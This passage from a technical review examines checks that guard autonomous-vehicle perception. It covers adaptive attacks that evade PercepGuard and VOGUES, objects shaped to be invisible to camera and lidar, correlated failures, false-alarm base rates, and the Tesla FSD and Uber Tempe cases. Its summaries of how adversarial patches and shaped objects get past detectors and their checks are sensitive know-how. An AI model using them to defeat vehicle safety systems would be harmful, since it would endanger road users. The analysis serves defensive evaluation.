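| PercepGuard | One patch or most of the image, and in some tests other sensors | Stored and simulated video; a small patch on the road | Yes |
| VOGUES | Pixels without a fixed limit, or surfaces that a projector can reach | Stored video, simulation and a small real projector | Yes, on a partly rebuilt version |
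| Box and mask comparison | Every pixel slightly | Stored images, apparently one pair of models | None known |
| CARLO | Up to 200 lidar points, moved together | Lidar data with false points added | None known |
| The 2026 defense that corrects classes | Simulated patches and projections | Recorded data | None known |

PercepGuard performed much worse in the outside test than in the original tests. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack that draws a system following a target by camera closer to that target. It tests PercepGuard using the network that Man and colleagues released. When the attack was designed to remain consistent over time, PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of cases on average, which is below its normal false alarm rate of about 5% on unattacked objects. In the original tests, the detection rate stayed above 85% even against the most successful adaptive patches.

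The two results aren't directly comparable. An attack on distance doesn't need to change the target's class, and PercepGuard checks only the class. The attacked version also used only the boxes from the last ten images, so the result doesn't apply to the version that uses speeds. Still, relying on the original figure for the version without speeds would be unwise until someone outside the team has repeated the test on a car's detector.

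An attacker may not need to know about the check. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's box slightly, so that the vehicle predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes because the object kept its class and moved plausibly. Adversarial training also helped little, lowering the collision rate only from 40% to 35%.

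A third team tested PercepGuard on the kind of attack it is meant for, with cars misclassified as pedestrians and an attacker who ignored the check. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. Man and colleagues' published rates would give an F1 score of about 0.97 if half of the tracks were attacked. The lower score may be due to the small sample or to differences in how the team built the sequences. The team was also promoting a rival defense, which scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

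### What makes an adaptive test convincing

The two re-evaluation papers also explain how to recognize a weak test, and some of their advice applies to the vehicle checks. An attacker who knows about a defense should do clearly better than one who doesn't. If that attacker doesn't, Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a sign that the attack is faulty. It is reasonable to suspect the same when more effort makes an attack worse. This happened with the lane verifier, where repeating the two stages of the attack slightly reduced its success.

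The attack should also optimize for exactly what would evade the check. Otherwise, it can score better on its objective without getting closer to doing so. The adaptive attack on the box and mask comparison has this weakness, because its objective rewards agreement on candidate objects instead of final matches.

Another useful test is to remove the limit on how much the attacker may change. An unlimited attack must succeed eventually, if only by replacing the whole input, so an attack that still fails contains an error. This is how Tramèr and colleagues first suspected a problem with the test of the speech check.

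Carlini and Wagner ask developers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper on the lane verifier does this, and the figure is much worse than its headline result. Carlini and Wagner also want developers to publish their code, which was unavailable, even on request, for seven of the ten checks they tested, so they had to rebuild those. The *FlyTrap* researchers found that the motion network in VOGUES was also unavailable, and trained a replacement following the original setup. If an attack succeeds against a rebuilt check, the original developers can object that their own version would have resisted it.

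No standard program can replace attacking a check by hand. Tramèr and colleagues found that an automated set of attacks only partly succeeded against two defenses that they broke completely by hand. The automated attacks also couldn't be applied directly to many defenses that detect attacks. A carmaker would therefore need to hire people to attack each new check, and again after every significant change.

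### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders reply that a check can be useful even if it can be beaten. Muller and colleagues argue that evading VOGUES takes changes 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on trackers, which makes an attack much less practical. *Attack as Defense* (2021) makes the same argument for a check on image classifiers. The paper concedes that an adaptive attack is feasible, but such an attack distorts the image heavily, so the paper suggests adding a second check for that distortion.

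How much it helps to make an attack harder depends on what the attacker is able to do. With the randomized check that Carlini and Wagner tested, attacks on small color photographs needed about five times as much distortion, but people still couldn't see the changes, so the check gave little protection against digital attacks. Evading VOGUES requires plainly visible changes, and making them in daylight would take a projector that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would deter most people, though perhaps not a government.

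It also matters whether the attacker has to pay again for each attack. Designing a pattern may take months of work and a lot of computing time, but anyone can then print it. If a million cars run the same software, the cost per attack becomes very small. Equipment that has to be at the scene, such as a bright projector or a device next to the speed sensor, remains expensive each time.

Published estimates of how hard a check is to evade can be too high, because they are based on the best attack that the developers found. The speech check seemed to resist three adaptive attacks until a better one evaded it with hardly any additional distortion. The factor of 30 for VOGUES could also shrink if someone finds a better attack. Certified masking avoids this problem because its proofs cover every possible patch of the stated size, but the proofs hold for only a minority of objects.

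Finally, the attacker can switch to a different attack. If VOGUES makes it hard to hide a pedestrian, projecting an image of one is still easy, and VOGUES doesn't flag it. But someone who just wants to cause a crash could drop an object on the road, so a check is worthwhile against that person if it makes patches less attractive than cruder methods. Making patches modestly harder to use may be enough for that.

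Adding more checks makes an attack harder only if each one forces the attacker to do something different. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense in which three neural networks voted on the same image, and a simple attack on the networks' average output reduced the defense's accuracy to 1.5%. A lidar check is harder to defeat with the same attack, because a pattern designed for the camera doesn't change where the laser beams are reflected. The attacker would need a second device and would have to aim it at a moving vehicle while the first attack was working.

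## Whether the detector and its check fail together

An external check helps only if it works in the scenes where the detector fails. If fog, a shared sensor or a gap in the training data makes both fail at once, the vehicle gets neither a correct detection nor an alarm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Fooling a camera and a lidar with one attack is difficult, but dense fog can impair both.

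### When multiplying failure rates is wrong

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and a check that looks for pedestrians on its own misses 1 in 100. The chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{detector misses})\times P(\text{check misses}\mid\text{detector misses})$$

The last factor is the check's miss rate among the pedestrians the detector missed, which can differ a lot from its miss rate among all pedestrians. If the two failures are unrelated, the factor is still 1 in 100, and the detector and the check both miss the same 1 pedestrian in 100,000. If the check fails whenever the detector does, the factor is 1, and they both miss the same 1 in 1,000. The vehicle is then no safer than without the check, even though the check finds 99% of all pedestrians.

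Most real pairs probably lie between these extremes. In the invented example below, fog or darkness makes 1% of pedestrians hard to see. Among those pedestrians, and separately among the other 99%, the detector and the check fail independently of each other.

| Pedestrians | Share of all | Detector misses | Check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Easy to see | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
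| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, but about 1 pedestrian in 4,000 is now missed by both components. That is 25 times the rate you get by multiplying the overall miss rates, and nearly all of these pedestrians are in the small group that is hard to see.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

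$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates of the two components, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing in a particular scene. The covariance is positive if the same scenes are difficult for both. In the example, it is about 24 times as large as the product p_A p_B. It can be negative if the check works best where the detector works worst, but Littlewood and Rushby expect it to be positive in general.

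Some published detection rates already count only cases where the detector was wrong, as the first formula requires. In the main tests of PercepGuard, Man and colleagues counted only cars that the detector had misclassified, so the detection rate of at least 99.6% means that the last factor in the formula was at most 0.4%. This figure applies only to those attacks on that dataset, not to fog or to an attacker who targets both components.

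### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides which output to use. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.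 They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 others gave the right output in more than 99.9% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

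In some pairs, one program failed every test that the other failed. For example, one program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936, including all 323 of those. If the failures had been unrelated, the two programs would probably never have failed the same test. The Irvine program was right more than 99.9% of the time, but it would have been useless as a check on the Virginia program.

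The programmers independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero or 180 degrees but not both. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

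The experiment covered one problem, none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson don't claim in the original paper that using several versions is pointless. Littlewood and Rushby cite the experiments as evidence that the benefit can be considerable on average, although nobody can determine from them how reliable a particular system is.

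More testing can't easily settle whether a particular detector and its check fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even a modest target of 1 joint failure in 100,000 scenes would take about 300,000 independent scenes without a joint failure to demonstrate with 95% confidence. By comparison, PercepGuard's road tests included 45 attacks, and VOGUES's included 101.

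According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheap to write. A second perception model can also be cheap, since a developer can train it on the same data as the first. But if those data contain no overturned trucks, both models lack the examples they need, even if different teams designed them.

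### When one component may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is justified. It grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Engineers might reasonably believe that its design contains no dangerous faults, although they can't be certain.

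Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it would never fail to act when needed, however long it ran. Their argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two systems together can't fail, because either one can shut down the reactor.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. The two systems together can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
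4. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one emergency to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail in this emergency, so multiplying the two probabilities is correct.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate:

$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\times p_B$$

In this formula, p_B is the probability that B has any dangerous fault, not its failure rate. If A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and B has a 1% chance of containing such a fault, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

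A learned check with a measured miss rate of 1 in 100 pedestrians is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 rather than 1 in 100. The limit is then 1 in 1,000, the same as for the detector alone. Littlewood and Rushby write that a single failure in testing destroys the claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the whole component. VOGUES missed some of the attacks in its tests, so it could not qualify as possibly perfect.

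A learned check can still be useful despite this limit. The limit assumes that an imperfect check fails every time the detector does, which is probably far too pessimistic for VOGUES. But a developer who wants to claim a lower joint failure rate has to measure how often the two fail together. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" component in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A check that misses one pedestrian in 100 is also far from quasi-perfect.

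Even a perfect component can't help if both depend on the same faulty part or the same wrong assumption. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C for such shared causes:

$$P(\text{system fails})\lesssim C+p_A\times p_B$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also the lowest figure British nuclear regulators recommend accepting for common-cause faults. In the example above, this value doubles the limit to 2 in 100,000. For a vehicle whose detector and check read the same camera, C may well be much larger, because one dirty lens affects both. Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar weakness in aviation. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software mishandled false spikes in sensor data. Airbus uses separately designed software for flight control, but this sensor processing had no separately designed backup.

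### Similar models or different ones

Giving a second model a different architecture from the first is not enough to prevent the same attack from fooling both. Muller and colleagues cite earlier research in which a pattern computed for one model also fooled another that had a different architecture but similar weaknesses. They designed VOGUES to use models with "orthogonal vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses unlike those of the detector and tracker.

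Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they compared boxes with masks. Their best pairs had similar architectures and the same type of backbone. An attack on one model usually fooled the other too, but in a different way, so their outputs disagreed strongly. When the backbones differed, the attack often left the second model fairly accurate, and the outputs disagreed less. These pairs also agreed less on clean images, which made it harder to choose a threshold.

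One poor model may explain part of the difference. Mask2Former, the only segmentation model in the tests with a transformer backbone, reported many false objects even on clean images, so its lower scores may reflect its own errors more than any drawback of combining different designs.

The recommendation also depends on the attacker targeting only one model. Similar models extract similar features, which probably makes it easier for an attacker who knows about both to find one pattern that controls both outputs. The paper's adaptive attack should have tested this, but it apparently used only one pair, and that pair was dissimilar: the detector had a transformer backbone and the segmentation model a conventional one. Chen and colleagues report no comparable result for the similar pairs they recommend, and they write that separate backbones may be more robust "from a security perspective" than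 a shared one.

Their check also measures only whether the two models disagree, so it can miss errors they share. When an attack makes both models output false objects, those objects can vary in many ways and rarely match. But if both models miss the same pedestrian, the check counts this as agreement. The attack in the experiment filled the images with false objects, which makes pairs of similar models look better. The check would have much more difficulty detecting fog that hides a car from both models, or a patch that removes one pedestrian from both outputs.

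When the attack targeted Faster R-CNN, the similar Mask R-CNN lost more than 90% of its accuracy, while the dissimilar Mask2Former lost only about half. A vehicle that pairs Faster R-CNN with Mask2Former could therefore still get some correct detections from Mask2Former after an alarm.

For a vehicle, the approach behind VOGUES is therefore the better starting point, especially against removal attacks and natural failures. Similar pairs are good at detecting attackers who ignore the check, but those attackers are the easiest to catch. Adding more models isn't a safe way to avoid choosing between the two approaches. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the number of tasks in a system matters less than how vulnerable each one is, and that adding a vulnerable task can make the system less robust.

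### Objects hidden from camera and lidar at once

A second sensor is more independent than a second model that uses the same image, but an object's shape affects both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues exploited this shared dependence in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), the first study of attacks on camera and lidar at once. They used an optimization program to change the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until neither the camera model nor the lidar model recognized it, and then 3D-printed the result.

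The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases against the fusion software of open-source driving systems. In simulated drives, the vehicle hit the object every time. An attacker needs no electronics at the scene and doesn't have to aim anything at a moving car. A check that compares camera detections with lidar detections would raise no alarm, because the object would be missing from both.

Later attacks have instead reached both sensors through the vehicle's data. For example, AION rated frozen camera and lidar streams as normal. Both kinds of attack make the two sources wrong in the same way, so a check that looks for conflict between the sources misses them.

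But the printed object is solid, so the laser beams still hit it and return points. The failure occurs in the network that matches those points to known types of object. A simpler program that only checked for something solid in the lane might still detect it.

### Looking for any obstacle in the path

Some engineers conclude that the second component shouldn't repeat the detector's task. To avoid a collision, a vehicle has to detect that something is ahead and measure how far away it is and how fast it is approaching, but it doesn't have to identify the object as a sofa, a cone or a pedestrian. A separate safety channel that does only the necessary detection and measurement can be much simpler than a detector, and engineers have a better chance of proving what it can do.

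The idea resembles the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A switch transfers control to a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, before the machine leaves the states from which that controller can keep it safe. Littlewood and Rushby mention similar designs in aircraft, where simple monitors check complex systems, and in some pacemakers, where a hardware circuit backs up the more complex software.

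Bansal, Kim and colleagues applied this to vehicles in *Perception Simplex*. They determined which obstacles an existing lidar algorithm, which uses geometry rather than a neural network, is certain to detect and under what conditions. The safety channel compares the algorithm's results with the neural detector's output and starts a corrective action, such as braking, if the detector has missed an obstacle that the vehicle might hit. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not its class. The researchers tested the design in simulation.

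Zoox says its robotaxis have a system of this kind, called the Collision Avoidance System, which runs alongside the main driving software, checks the vehicle's path for obstacles and can make the vehicle brake.

A geometric algorithm comes closer to Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" component than any learned check does. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that it reports every object above a certain size within a certain distance, as long as the lidar returns enough points. If the lidar can't return enough points through heavy smoke, the check can't be called perfect in those conditions, because Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfection" to a component's whole design, not just to its software.

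A channel that ignored classes could have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe, because it would not have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time her classification changed, as Uber's system did. It might still have braked too late, since it would also have had to predict that she would keep walking into the lane.

A channel that detects only obstacles can't replace the other checks. It can't detect a missing stop sign or a lane line that doesn't exist, and someone who injects false lidar points may be able to trigger it. It works best with a sensor that measures distance directly. A car with only cameras has to estimate distance from images, so the detector and its check again depend on the same cameras.

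### Tesla's warning system in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the largest real example of a camera-only system with a check on its own input. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to remove radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" at the same time. This software monitors FSD and is supposed to recognize when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, and to warn the driver.

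NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and has since identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

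In those additional crashes, the perception software and its check apparently failed together. Both relied on the same cameras, so the check had to recognize glare or fog in the same images where it hid the vehicle ahead. If an image still looks normal, as when a bright haze resembles empty sky, the check can fail for the same reason as the detector. Fog and glare would have affected radar less, although radar has its own weaknesses.

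The crashes don't show how often the warning system fails, because investigators rarely see the drives on which it warned the driver in time. NHTSA also notes that gaps in Tesla's data and labeling may have left some crashes unreported. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

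In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The agency still describes the problem as an alleged defect. On July 2, 2026, it sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), asking the company to describe the conditions that the system can't recognize. It also requested all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only design. Tesla had until August 12 to reply.

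NHTSA also requested the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and missed cases for two versions of the warning software. These figures would give a miss rate. The most important rate, though, is how often the software misses poor visibility when FSD has also failed to detect something ahead. Tesla could calculate that only by matching each missed warning with what FSD detected at the same moment.

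A timely warning can also fail if the driver doesn't notice it. The agency asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen may miss a silent yellow message, and the car then still depends on the impaired cameras.

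## False alarms and what the vehicle does after an alarm

How often an external check raises false alarms limits what the vehicle can do in response. Drivers can miss a silent yellow message, but they also learn to ignore a warning that comes every minute. PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with its movement, has a false positive rate of 5%. Because a vehicle passes many objects in an hour, even that rate would produce many false alarms.

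### How many alarms are real

Suppose a vehicle tracks 1,200 objects an hour, or one new object every three seconds, and the check judges each track once. At a false positive rate of 5%, the check raises 60 false alarms an hour. To raise only one in 1,000 hours of driving, it would need a false positive rate of about 8 in 10 million, which is 60,000 times lower.

The assumption of 1,200 objects is modest. The BDD100K videos that Man and colleagues used for PercepGuard contain about 130,000 objects in just under 18 hours of driving, or more than 7,000 an hour.

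The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers target one track in 10 million, which means one attack in about 8,300 hours of driving. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Here p is the share of tracks under attack, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. The table assumes the check detects 99% of attacks.

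| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 an hour | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 12 an hour | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 8 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 9 |

Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change these figures. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. It concludes that, contrary to what people had thought, the false alarm rate limits the performance of such software under reasonable assumptions. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the necessary false alarm rate may be too low to achieve in some cases.

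A very low rate is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a check's false positive rate is below 8 in 10 million, a developer would need about 3.6 million independent clean tracks with no false alarms. At 1,200 tracks an hour, that takes 3,000 hours of driving. The test part of BDD100K has 200 videos of 40 seconds each, a little over two hours in total.

A larger share of alarms would be justified if the check also caught the detector's ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than attacks. If the detector misclassified one track in 1,000 and the check detected 99% of these errors, about one alarm in 50 would be justified. But 99% is the detection rate for attacks, and the rate for ordinary mistakes could be much lower.

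### Fewer objects and repeated alarms

Most of the objects a vehicle tracks, such as parked cars and people on the far sidewalk, don't affect its driving. If only one track in 20 comes near the planned path and the check ignores the rest, the 60 false alarms an hour drop to three. PoseGuard, which checks data shared between vehicles, selects objects this way.

This selection can still miss a hazard when the vehicle's predictions are wrong. Until 1.5 seconds before impact in the 2018 Tempe crash, the Uber software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the vehicle's path. A check limited to objects in the path would have excluded her until then.

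The system could also require several alarms about the same object. If a check had to flag the object in five separate judgments and its errors were unrelated, only about 3 in 10 million clean tracks would trigger an alarm. That would meet the target of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and the detection rate would fall only from 99% to 95%.

But successive errors are related, because a car with an oddly shaped trailer looks just as odd a second later. If half of the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, 30 an hour remain however often the check repeats its judgment. PercepGuard's judgments overlap especially strongly because its network carries a summary of all earlier boxes forward to each new box.

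Repeating the check can increase the number of false alarms if a single mismatch is enough to raise one. In Man and colleagues' published algorithm, PercepGuard compares the classes again with every new box and raises an alarm at any mismatch once the track is long enough. A car that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 images a second goes through about 300 comparisons. The published false alarm rate of 5% appears to count one decision per track, so the share of tracks with at least one false alarm may be higher.

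Waiting for more evidence also delays the alarm. If each of the five judgments uses a new second of movement, a vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers about 70 meters before the alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. A vehicle approaching a pedestrian has only seconds, whereas a network administrator may be able to wait.

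### What the vehicle can do

An alarm can lead to anything from an entry in a log file to a full stop. The table compares six responses.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Record it and drive on | Nothing changes on the road | The vehicle acts on the wrong perception |
| Warn the planner | The vehicle may leave more room than necessary | The outcome depends on how the planner uses the warning |
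| Assume the more dangerous class | The vehicle may brake for a car as if it were a person | A pedestrian labeled as a car is safer, but a car labeled as a pedestrian still causes braking |
| Slow down | Traffic behind has to slow too | A crash is less severe, but the vehicle may still hit an object it can't detect |
| Hand over to a driver | Frequent requests teach the driver to ignore them | The driver may react too late, and a robotaxi has no driver |
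| Stop | The vehicle may block the road or be hit from behind | The vehicle avoids what is ahead, but an attacker may have wanted it to stop |

Stopping after an alarm makes creation attacks worse, because an attacker who projects a pedestrian onto the road, or uses a patch to make a car look like a person, wants the vehicle to brake. Someone who knows how the vehicle responds could also attack the check alone, with a pattern that raises an alarm without fooling the detector. Driving on after an alarm, however, does nothing to counter removal attacks.

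Recording alarms takes very few resources and can still be useful across a fleet. If dozens of cars raise an alarm at the same stop sign, someone can inspect it. This doesn't help the first car, and a screen on a moving vehicle won't cause repeated alarms in one place.

PercepGuard's developers recommend sending the planner a warning instead of an instruction to ignore the object, because the alarm may be a false positive. When PercepGuard flags an object labeled "person", the object may well be a person who is moving unusually, and a vehicle that discarded it might hit them. At the rates assumed above, discarding every flagged object would remove about 500,000 correctly labeled objects for each mislabeled one. Even the mislabeled object is usually a real car that the vehicle has to avoid.

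Man and colleagues treat planning as out of scope, so they don't specify how the planner should respond to a warning. It could keep a larger distance, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and brake hard only if another source confirms the danger. They suggest that PercepGuard's prediction could become one of several votes on the object's true class. That would give the planner more definite information, but it would also let PercepGuard's errors change the result.

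Handing control to the driver after an alarm is less safe than it seems. The NTSB reviewed research on people monitoring automated systems and found that they are very poor at noticing failures, especially rare ones. A driver who has seen nothing go wrong for months is badly prepared for a real alarm, and a driver who gets 60 false alarms an hour has good reason to ignore the next one.

### The delay before braking in Tempe

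The Uber test vehicle in Tempe was designed to wait one second before responding to an imminent collision, in case the alarm was false. Its software kept changing the pedestrian's class, discarding her tracking history each time, and did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. The vehicle then did nothing about the pedestrian for one second.

Uber called this "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision took braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 meters per second cubed. For one second, or until the human operator took over, the software held back the brakes while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. According to the NTSB, Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.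 The operator got no alert when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it couldn't prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the crash. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down toward her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

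The delay was only part of the problem. The software had already lost more than four seconds to its changing classifications before the delay began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, if the software had then started braking immediately but kept its limit on how quickly braking could increase, the vehicle would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

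The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, since such a system will produce false alarms. It criticizes combining the delay with the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable. It also found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the NTSB's view, Uber had not adequately recognized that operators become complacent.

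The vehicle also had a separate safety channel, Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Anyone who adds a check that can brake also has to settle which system takes priority.

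Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably a best case. In separate track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research center, the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

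### What a consistency check might have changed

According to the NTSB's data, the pedestrian's classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact. A simple check that counted such changes could have raised an alarm by the end of that period. The NTSB did not examine whether an external check like this would have prevented the crash.

The vehicle was then about 50 meters from the point of impact. Even within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 meters to stop, so braking immediately could have prevented the crash. But the software would have had to brake for an object it had placed in the next lane or treated as stationary. If it braked for every object whose class kept changing, it might have stopped often for bushes and parked bicycles. Nobody has published how often classes changed for harmless objects on that route, so the false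 positive rate of such a check is unknown.

It is less clear what PercepGuard would have done. A "vehicle" that crosses the road at walking pace doesn't move like a vehicle, so a mismatch is plausible. However, PercepGuard needs an unbroken track, and the Uber software discarded an object's history each time it changed the object's class. PercepGuard also has no "other" class to compare with the object's movement.

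Any alarm would also have needed a response. If the system had applied the same one-second delay and then left the response to the operator, the alarm would have gained time only if it came early enough. A warning sound 2.7 seconds before impact might have made the operator look up, but she would still have had to understand the situation and brake.

Uber fixed these faults inside its driving software instead of adding a check on classes. The new version keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and accounts for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

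### False braking in vehicles on the road

Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking. NHTSA has investigated several manufacturers after reports that their automatic emergency braking activated for no reason. These cases show what can happen when a vehicle acts on a false alarm, although the braking systems involved are not external checks on a detector.

The most serious reports concern model year 2017 to 2022 trucks made by Daimler Truck North America. NHTSA writes that the system may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly, which endangers other motorists. The agency counted 347 reports, including 24 of crashes or fires and 13 of incidents with injuries. The Brake Report, a trade publication, mentions one fatality, but NHTSA's table is unclear because it lists one fatal incident and zero deaths. In October 2025, the agency moved the investigation to the engineering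 analysis stage. The reports come from drivers and the manufacturer, and NHTSA has not confirmed that false braking caused each crash.

Two investigations of passenger cars involve fewer reported crashes:

- For the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, The Brake Report lists 69 consumer complaints, eight reports of injuries and two crashes.
- For certain Honda Insight and Passport models, Insurance Journal (2024) reports 46 complaints, including three crashes or fires and two injuries, among 250,712 vehicles.

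The complaints don't give a false alarm rate, since most drivers probably don't report an event that causes no harm, but they do show how few reports can start an investigation. If each of the Hondas drove 300 hours a year and braked for no reason once in 1,000 hours, together they would have about 75,000 false activations a year. That rate may be acceptable for a warning to the planner, but it's far too high for hard braking.

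According to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident database, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Reports had dropped sharply after software updates, no crashes or injuries were on record, and the agency considered the risk low. The braking was linked to Autopilot and related driver-assistance functions, which NHTSA distinguished from automatic emergency braking.

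The Brake Report adds that the decline coincided with two updates in early 2022 and with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It doesn't establish which change helped. Removing a sensor can reduce false braking because fewer signals conflict, but that sensor might have detected a car in fog. NHTSA's separate investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility concerns that risk.

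### Robotaxis waiting for confirmation

Asking a person for help seems safer than braking hard, and it works well as long as few vehicles ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a vehicle may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe.

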